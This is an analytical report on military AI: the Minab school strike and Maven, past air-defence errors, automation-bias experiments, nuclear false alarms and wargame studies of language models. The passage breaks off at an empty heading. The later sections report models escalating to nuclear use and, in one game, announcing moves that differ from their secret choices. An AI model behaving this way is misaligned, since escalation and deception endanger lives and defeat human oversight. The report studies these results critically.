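Maven's computer vision was roughly 60% accurate at identifying objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% accurate in bad weather or poor visibility, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Military Times. Misidentification matters most when forces are looking for moving vehicles or people. Minab was a fixed site that analysts had described years earlier, so Maven could pass on the false description without making an error itself.

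Anthropic's Claude reportedly ranked targets inside Maven, but accounts differ on what else it did. Albergotti says it scanned and summarised documents, and Military Times says it drafted legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. In the account of the preliminary inquiry, however, Claude did not directly create targets. If Claude did draft legal justifications, it could have made a false record more persuasive, because a fluent argument for striking a naval base gives a lawyer no reason to doubt that the base exists.

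### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood on land that once belonged to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite pictures from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a barrier separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. The school had a website and was active on social media, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

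American records still listed it as a Guard facility. In 2019 an analyst examining possible targets noticed the changes and noted them in a digital tool that had no link to MIDB. Others reviewed the building several times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. The no-strike lists were also known to be out of date, Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, told the Associated Press. Updates to them stopped when the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the office responsible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

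In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff had only days to assess them. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises CNN's reporting that much of the intelligence was more than ten years old. Analysts updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and left many fixed sites unverified.

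The target-development software warned that some records needed checking. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that senior commanders bypassed those warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike. If the warnings covered a large part of the list, they could not single out the school, and checking every flagged record would have taken far longer than a few days. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the military needed more than a year to update the critical information on several thousand targets in the country. The commanders' realistic options were probably to strike fewer targets or to strike many that nobody had checked.

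Centcom, the American command for the Middle East, had a ten-person team working to prevent civilian harm until Hegseth's cuts reduced it to one person. Such teams map the civilians and civilian buildings around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. Their review was routine, though not mandatory, but none of them reviewed the Minab site. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about it. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that Centcom later refilled a handful of the posts.

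### The strike and the death toll

Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 on the morning of 28 February. Teachers in Minab decided to send the children home and phoned their parents. One father collected his ten-year-old son and was at a supermarket about ten minutes later when he heard the explosions. Bloomberg's sources said two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, but the Associated Press could not confirm how many munitions struck it. The attack also damaged at least five buildings in the Guard compound.

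Iran shut down the internet that day and kept most foreign journalists out, so outsiders had to work out the death toll from a distance. The figures range from 156 to 182, including Iranian officials' figure of 175, according to the Miami Herald.

| Who gave the figure | Deaths | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International | 156, including 120 children | Straight Arrow News |
| Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm | 157 to 168, including at least 123 children | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
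| Iranian officials | 175 | Miami Herald |
| Iranian state media | 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 | The New Arab |

Airwars's count is the best supported because it identified 157 of the dead by name: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. The figure of 182 may count some people twice. The Associated Press reports that state media put the total death toll at 168, and that Iran's football team wore badges with that number.

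### Was the software at fault?

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the humans who gather intelligence and compile target lists were to blame, because they had missed changes in the satellite pictures and public information about the school. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this error, since a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have revealed the school. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, agreed that the AI was not the main problem. He told Military Times that the missile had almost certainly hit the coordinates it was given.

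In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir rejects the blame and says that finding faults in the intelligence is not its responsibility. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts said the government was mainly responsible for the data, but that users' understanding of a tool often comes to differ from the terms of its contract.

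These accounts are compatible. People created the false record and left it uncorrected, the record entered the war plan through Maven, and some staff counted on a check that Maven did not perform. Belief in that check may also help explain why commanders felt able to bypass the database warnings, although no source has said so. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these functions had already caught some anomalies, so the check that staff had counted on was feasible.

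It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The false record would still have existed, and the Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list, so the site might have stayed on even a much shorter list. But staff would have needed hours for work that Maven did in minutes, and would have struggled to prepare 1,000 targets in a few days. With a smaller attack, they would have had more time to look at each site.

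An Air Force general from outside Centcom led the internal investigation and submitted the findings in April, but the Pentagon has kept them under review. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to delay publication until after the elections. Both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force the report's release. In November, the Republican congressman Thomas Massie cited Minab in articles of impeachment against Hegseth, according to *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*, a report by Iran's Mehr News Agency. The findings had still not appeared by early December. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.

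The UN mission had less access than the Pentagon but has published its conclusions. It found that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

### Why several reviewers can miss the same error

Adding reviewers may not help if they all miss the same errors. Suppose, as an invented example, that a list has 1,000 targets, of which 10 are wrong, and that three people each review every target and catch 80% of the wrong ones. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that a wrong target gets past all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. On average, 10 × 0.008 = 0.08 wrong targets remain, and only about one list in 13 still contains any. If all three miss the same targets, an average of 10 × 0.2 = 2 wrong targets remain, the same as with one reviewer.

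If all three reviewers rely on the same record and are misled by the same errors in it, the second and third catch nothing that the first missed. Two wrong targets then remain, 25 times as many as if the reviewers made mistakes independently.

Real reviewers probably fall in between. Say the shared record misleads all three reviewers about 10% of the wrong targets, and each reviewer separately misses about 11% of the rest. Each then catches about 80% overall, but all three miss 10% + 0.9 × 0.11³, or about 10.1%, so about one of the 10 wrong targets goes undetected. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared record, even though it accounts for only half of each reviewer's mistakes.

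If all the reviewers make the same errors, a fourth who uses the same record would catch nothing more. A fourth who checks a recent photograph or a public map, and who also catches 80% of wrong targets, would reduce the two remaining errors to 0.4 on average. Haste leaves more errors in every case. If each reviewer catches only half of ten wrong targets, three independent reviewers miss an average of 1.25, and three who make the same errors miss five.

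Minab resembles the case of fully shared errors. Investigators found high confidence in the site's military classification throughout the chain, according to The New Indian Express. Several specialists had accepted the target, which could reasonably reassure others, but they were largely relying on the same database entry. The civilian-harm team would have been a more independent check because it starts from the civilians in the area. Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any anomaly to a person. The Pentagon introduced an AI project along these lines in June 2026. Such a tool helps most if it uses information that the target database lacks.

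### When software misidentifies the target: Patriot in 2003

The Minab error began in a human record and lasted for years. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft after the system's own software misclassified them. The Patriot sorts objects by features such as speed and flight path, and its interceptors can destroy aircraft as well as missiles.

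On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that label were broad, covering many such missiles from around the world instead of only those Iraq was likely to have. The battery also sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had no direct link to their battalion headquarters, which might have had a fuller picture of the air traffic, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

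On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts that the unit received an order to make its launchers ready. The order was meant only as preparation, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

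In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. It found that the system was largely automatic and that crews had been trained to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, when people cannot keep up. But in 2003 there were few Iraqi missiles and tens of thousands of allied flights, so an unidentified object was far more likely to be friendly than the system's settings allowed for. The board recommended more human control over when the Patriot fires.

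In the Tornado case a person made the final decision, but had no more independent information than the reviewers of the Minab site. The jet's reply to the electronic query would have provided independent evidence. Without that reply, the crew had only a label from software they had learned to trust, and a minute to question it. In the F/A-18 case nobody made a separate decision to fire.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

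The Israeli army has used software to produce targets faster in Gaza. A system called the Gospel recommends buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said it produced 100 targets a day, whereas the army had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza. A second system, Lavender, deals with people, and accounts conflict on how the army used it.

In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it heavily early in the war despite knowing that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was male. The army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a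 database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently.

Outsiders cannot settle this, because the army has not released records of how its officers made their decisions. If the officers' figures are right, thousands of people were on the list by mistake. Any resulting deaths would fit the definition of an accident only loosely, because an army that accepts a known error rate has foreseen that some civilians would die, even if nobody wanted a particular civilian dead.

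### Does AI targeting spare civilians?

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept, an American news site, that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Albergotti similarly compares military AI with driverless cars, arguing that the cars have had some horrific accidents but fewer fatal ones overall than human drivers. The evidence on deaths is not yet conclusive even for cars, and AI-supported strikes have no equivalent of the mileage counts and crash reports that make a comparison possible. The Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI.

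The closest thing to a comparison comes from Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, used Airwars' records of alleged American strikes there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the figures, to which the last row adds a simple division:

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
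|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike, but the evidence for that rise is weaker. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 14% to just over 20%, and with only 64 strikes in the first period, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

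Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Either change could have raised civilian deaths without any AI, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. The figures cannot show that Maven caused the increase, but they don't support the claim that it made strikes safer.

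A more accurate system can still lead to more civilian deaths. If it halves the number of civilian deaths per strike but lets an army carry out three times as many strikes, total deaths rise by 50%. It is hard to tell from outside whether the extra strikes happen because of the software or because leaders want a bigger campaign, but Maven is meant partly to find more targets and speed up attacks on them.

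Shabibi also describes a case in which, unlike at Minab, Maven's software directed attention to the target. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, it detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and the survivor, Barakat, lost an arm. He said that he and his friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The software may well have detected the vehicle correctly, but that did not show who was inside. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

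The Iran war has added many more strikes but no clear measure of accuracy. In May Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told the Senate that Minab was the only incident of civilian casualties he knew of in more than 13,600 strikes. But the UN mission found that another American strike, on the same day as Minab, killed 22 people in Lamerd. Airwars tracked 1,000 incidents of harm across 14 countries during the 40-day war, though its count covers more than American strikes. To test whether Maven spares civilians, the Pentagon would have to compare similar targets struck under the same rules with and without it, and include harm reported by people outside the military.

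## Do military users trust AI recommendations too much or too little?

Some of the staff who prepared the Minab strike reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, which is the kind of overtrust that critics of military AI fear most. In experiments, however, soldiers and officer cadets have mostly resisted or ignored a machine's advice. These experiments were short and the participants were safe, so they are better evidence of how people are inclined to treat such advice than of how they treat it late in a long wartime shift.

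### When a little knowledge raises trust

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as wing and tail shape. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The adviser had either completed extensive testing and training or was still going through it. The experimenters decided at random whether the suggestion was right.

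Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated the rate at 20% for people with no background in AI, 25% for those with some and 16% for those with the most. They attribute the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. In this explanation, novices distrust AI, people with a little knowledge have heard what it can do but don't know where it fails, and experts know both.

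The evidence that the rate rises is better than the evidence that it falls at higher scores. The published coefficients imply that the rate peaks at an index score of about 0.42 and drops to 16% only at a score of about 1. No participant scored above 0.86, where the same formula gives about 19%, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31. The raw averages also decline among the highest scorers, but there were few of them.

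Changing an answer can be reasonable. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses little by following an adviser. The share of changes that were improvements is a better sign of good judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, that share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

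People deferred most to a fully trained human adviser, but they preferred an AI that was still in testing to a human who was still in training.

### West Point cadets against civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

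| | West Point cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| The same, adjusted, in rounds with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change their answer to follow correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The two sets of percentages for wrong advice differ because they are based on different rounds. The lower percentages are shares of all the easy rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and nobody could make this error. The higher ones come from a regression, a statistical model used to adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The regression leaves out the rounds with correct advice, about half the total, so the rates roughly double.

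Even the higher rates understate how often people dropped a right answer, because some first answers were wrong and matched the wrong advice. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, cadets dropped a right answer for wrong advice about 10% of the time, and civilians about 35%. By this rough estimate, the cadets' advantage is larger than in the published percentages.

The last row has a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues treat these cases as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups reject correct advice much more often than they accept wrong advice. They say they counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But random advice contradicts the first answer only half the time, and the totals of 516 and 1,592 are about what we'd expect for all the easy rounds with AI advice. If the advice was correct in half of those rounds, about 90% of the correct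 advice in each group would count as rejected. Many of these participants had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The 44% and 45% are therefore poor evidence of how much either group distrusts machines.

The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The reported overtrust at Minab was of this kind. To find such errors, researchers would have to withhold a warning and see whether participants noticed the danger themselves, but in this experiment a round without advice ended with the first answer.

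It is unclear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI than the civilians and were more sceptical of its accuracy, but neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted errors after controlling for whether a person was a cadet or a civilian. Military training may have helped. Other possible reasons are that West Point selects its students, that the cadets took the survey three years later, and that the civilians came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause.

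### Deciding whether to strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closer to real attack decisions than identifying aircraft on a screen does. The researchers ran two experiments on a replica of a real targeting system with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. One of them, the legal scholar Shereshevsky (2026), reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was widest when the expected harm to civilians was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no sign of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is one study "with clear limitations".

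The experiments tested which source people preferred, and preferring a human source is a mistake only if the software is at least as reliable. Demanding more from a machine may be sensible when many civilians could die, particularly if the officer doesn't know its error rate. A higher approval rate after an explanation also doesn't show that people are judging better. To show that, researchers would have to check whether explanations made people more likely both to approve good recommendations and to refuse bad ones.

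In an Australian experiment, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers 12 short video clips each and asked them to shoot, by clicking a mouse, only at people who showed hostile intent (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Some clips carried labels like those an object-recognition program would add, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor wrong labels significantly changed how often participants made the right decision.

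The researchers had told participants that the labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. The clips were also fairly clear, so participants could rely on their own eyes, whereas an officer reading a target record often has no direct view of the target and has to rely much more on what the system displays. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

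### Correct data, misread: the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar with computers to track aircraft and guide missiles, had recorded the plane's movements correctly. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the captain had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire, during a gun battle with Iranian boats.

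The plane had taken off from an airfield that Iran's air force also used, and was flying towards the ship. Soon after take-off, a crew member reported it as an F-14 fighter, apparently because the ship's equipment had picked up a military identification code, which the airliner was not sending. The operator had to adjust the query's range by hand to follow a moving aircraft, so the code may have come from another plane near the airfield. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else challenged the F-14 label.

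The plane was climbing, and Aegis had the right altitude, but when it was between 15 and 12 nautical miles away, a crew member began reporting that it was descending, as an attacker might. Twenty to 30 seconds after the first such report, the captain decided to fire. The investigation could not fully explain the misreading. Its leader, Rear Admiral Fogarty, thought stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

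Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, saying that the crew rejected Aegis's identification of the plane as a civilian airliner. But the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in his review of the investigation that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft, and that its sensors gave no clear sign that the plane was not an F-14. The crew therefore had no correct identification to reject. They disregarded correct altitude data and trusted a misleading identification signal within the same few minutes. The chairman doubted that the altitude error decided the outcome, because the captain faced an unidentified aircraft that was closing fast and had not answered his warnings.

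### Why real operations may produce more overtrust

The aircraft experiments probably make people look more independent than they are in real targeting. Participants answered before they saw the advice, and people are often reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given. Targeting software usually proposes the target first, so the reviewer starts from the machine's answer.

The advice in the aircraft experiments was also wrong about half the time, far more often than an army should tolerate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones of varying accuracy. A reviewer who has seen 300 good recommendations in a row has more reason to relax than someone in the sixth round of a survey, and West Point's cadets finished theirs in a median of 12 minutes. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's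 *AI for Military Support* (2026) asked whether the Israeli personnel behaved differently because researchers were studying them.

A careful reviewer also needs time. If checking a target properly takes 15 minutes, one person can check 32 in an eight-hour shift. If commanders expect 100, even a sceptical reviewer has less than five minutes for each. Kahn and colleagues report that, using Maven, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did targeting work comparable to that of a cell of more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. This saves a great deal of labour, but it leaves far fewer people to notice a mistake.

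*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes reported target reviews of under a minute to fatigue and pressure to produce targets as well as to automation bias. Jon Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer, argues in an article republished by Georgia Tech (2026) that Israel's lax rules of engagement probably explain civilian deaths more than automation bias does. If a commander has decided to accept a certain rate of error, a reviewer who approves a doubtful target may be following the rules.

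Procedures that require people to accept a machine's output are sometimes right. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more safely than they can. Such procedures become dangerous when they require more trust than the system's accuracy warrants, as the Patriot's did in 2003. A survey of individuals cannot detect this problem because participants are free to reject the machine's output. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying it with teams in a laboratory.

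### What helps people judge a machine's advice

The cadets' results fit the idea that training helps, though no experiment described here assigned soldiers to training at random. But training for calm conditions may not be enough. The crew of the Vincennes had trained with Aegis for a year, including in simulated combat, but had never been in a real battle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends changing the design of systems and the organisation's processes as well as training users. Its evidence comes from case studies of Tesla's Autopilot, airliners, and Army and Navy air defence.

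Telling users how well a system has been tested also changes their behaviour. Cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. Comparable civilians responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The cadets' response was sensible, but the adviser was wrong equally often in both cases, so the label gave them no information about its accuracy. Such a label helps only if the tests behind it are sound and resemble the conditions of use.

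Specific results about a system's accuracy are probably more useful than a general warning, which in the Australian experiment may have led people to ignore good advice along with bad. A reviewer who knows that Maven's detections are much less accurate in bad weather can tell when to check them more carefully.

Explanations reduced the Israeli participants' resistance to the software and, according to *Black Box Warfare*, made them evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully. But Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that overly simple or overly demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation based on a false record, like the one for the Minab site, will also repeat that record's error.

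According to the same research, the most effective designs prompt users to question an output and verify it independently. To do that, users need a display that makes the relevant evidence easy to see. After the Vincennes shootdown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended that the Navy consider showing on Aegis's large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, so that the crew would not have to work it out from changing numbers.

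A targeting team could also ask reviewers to describe a site from a recent image before showing them the database's label, as participants in the aircraft experiments answered before they saw the advice. This would be far less thorough than updating the record, but at Minab the satellite images already showed signs of a school. If each description took ten minutes, 21 people could review 1,000 targets in an eight-hour day.

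## Could AI advice push a crisis towards war by accident?

A wrong recommendation about a building can kill the people inside it, but a mistake about another country's intentions could provoke that country into a response that seems to prove the recommendation right. No known war has begun this way, so the evidence comes from Cold War false alarms and from simulated crises in which language models make the decisions.

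### How advice on both sides could feed a spiral

In a hypothetical example, country A moves air-defence units towards a border because it fears a raid. Country B's software detects the move, rates it as likely preparation for an attack and ranks dispersing B's missile launchers first among possible responses. B disperses them. A's software then detects launchers leaving their bases, which would also happen before an attack, and recommends putting bombers on alert. Every step is defensive, but each looks threatening to the other side.

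Such spirals are much older than AI, but software can speed them up and narrow the choices. If "wait an hour" is not on the software's list of responses, a hurried staff may not consider it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such software may favour moves that make tactical sense but ignore the political consequences.

In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on two sides would react to each other faster than people could intervene. He named it after the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices plunging within minutes. An exchange can halt trading and cancel some trades afterwards, but nobody can do the same for missile strikes.

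The argument applies best where machines already act at high speed, as in air defence and cyber operations. A war between states usually takes much longer to start, because armies need days to move and heads of state decide whether to fight. Two automated systems could exchange fire in seconds, but leaders could still treat the clash as an accident if they believed it was one. The danger from AI advice is slower, but the advice can influence the leaders' own decisions.

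### What stopped the false alarms

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, reported a large Soviet strike. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had mistakenly inserted a training tape that simulated one, and the system sent the data across the American nuclear command network. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Six minutes later, satellites had still not confirmed a launch, and leaders decided against retaliation. Radar sites saw nothing either. There was some scepticism from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

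In June 1980 the same network raised two more alarms. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that bomber crews again manned their aircraft on 3 June. NORAD constantly tested its communication lines with messages in the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Officers became suspicious because the totals on the screens kept changing and differed between command posts. The satellites and radars showed no attack. In 1985 the GAO, the US government's audit office, told Congress that the chip cost 46 cents and that correcting the fault, the lax test procedures and a related facility problem cost more than $16 million.

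The Soviet alarm on 26 September 1983 came at a worse time, less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner. Satellites indicated that several American Minuteman missiles were on their way (UPI, 2019). The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because he thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles and he distrusted the new satellite system. Ground radar later detected no missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

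| Alarm | Cause | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1979 | Training tape in a live computer | Satellites and radars showed no attack |
| United States, 1980 | Failed chip and a poor message format | Inconsistent numbers; satellites and radars showed no attack |
| Soviet Union, 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | An officer's judgement that the attack made no sense |

Calm relations and independent sensors make it easier to recognise a false alarm. Suppose a warning system catches every real attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. In calm times, when the chance of an attack on any given day might be one in a million, an alarm has only about a 0.1% chance of being real. In a severe crisis, when the daily chance might be one in 1,000, the same alarm is about as likely to be real as false. If a second, independent sensor that detects 99% of attacks then shows nothing, the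 probability of an attack falls from about 50% to about 1%.

AI advice could make both parts of this calculation worse. Software that repeatedly describes a rival's moves as hostile raises leaders' estimate of the danger before any alarm sounds. Software that merges satellite, radar and intelligence data into one summary can hide the kind of disagreement between sources that exposed the American false alarms. If every command post relies on that summary, one error in it could mislead them all.

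### What language models do in simulated crises

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation, one model played all eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis, and each model played each scenario ten times. Every action had an escalation score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

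All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. Even without an initial crisis, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. In that scenario, 0.2% of its actions were nuclear strikes, or about one per simulation, since each simulation had hundreds of actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 used no nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7% of its actions, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it."

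Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of this experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B, to see whether users could restrain it. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that users can reduce escalation, but the nations still escalated over the 14 days. The experiment also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their other goals, so a calmer model might just be giving in. Prompts can probably also make a model more aggressive, since 50 words were enough to calm this one.

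Those studies had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same fictional crisis near Taiwan to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three models simulating such teams. Players advised the American president, first on the rules for using a new AI weapon and then on what to do after it had killed Chinese militia members by mistake. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. This was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for the newer GPT-4o.

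The models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to recommend letting the AI weapon select targets automatically. The models did worst at simulating debate among the players, which Lamparth and colleagues describe as a "farcical harmony". Telling the models that all the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference. Staff who use a model to simulate a range of opinions might therefore get the same opinion repeatedly.

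### Payne's nuclear games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash compete in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear powers, over 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war.

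Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. The other side de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear moves. This is the spiral that critics fear, although AI models played both sides.

The 95% figure counts games in which a model went at least as high as tactical nuclear use on Payne's scale, but the scale places a threat of strategic attack above that level. A model that only made such a threat could therefore count as having used nuclear weapons. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), a summary from Payne's university, King's College London, applies the figure to threats. Payne's paper also gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, so the two measures are easy to confuse.

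Full nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and the game's random accidents raised it to the maximum. These accidents, which occurred in 86% of the games, represented technical failures and unauthorised actions, and only the side that suffered one knew it was unintended. The title of the forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* highlights how much they shaped the results. Accidents are a serious danger in real crises, but Payne chose how often they occurred in the game.

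The game also rewarded escalation. In each turn, territory moved towards the side that had chosen the more escalatory action, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A model that conceded would therefore lose ground unless its opponent conceded at least as much. Nuclear fighting weakened both sides' forces, but the player had no citizens to lose. Some scenarios also included a warning that the model's opportunity "may not come again". These conditions make it much less surprising that no model backed down.

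### The same model under different rules

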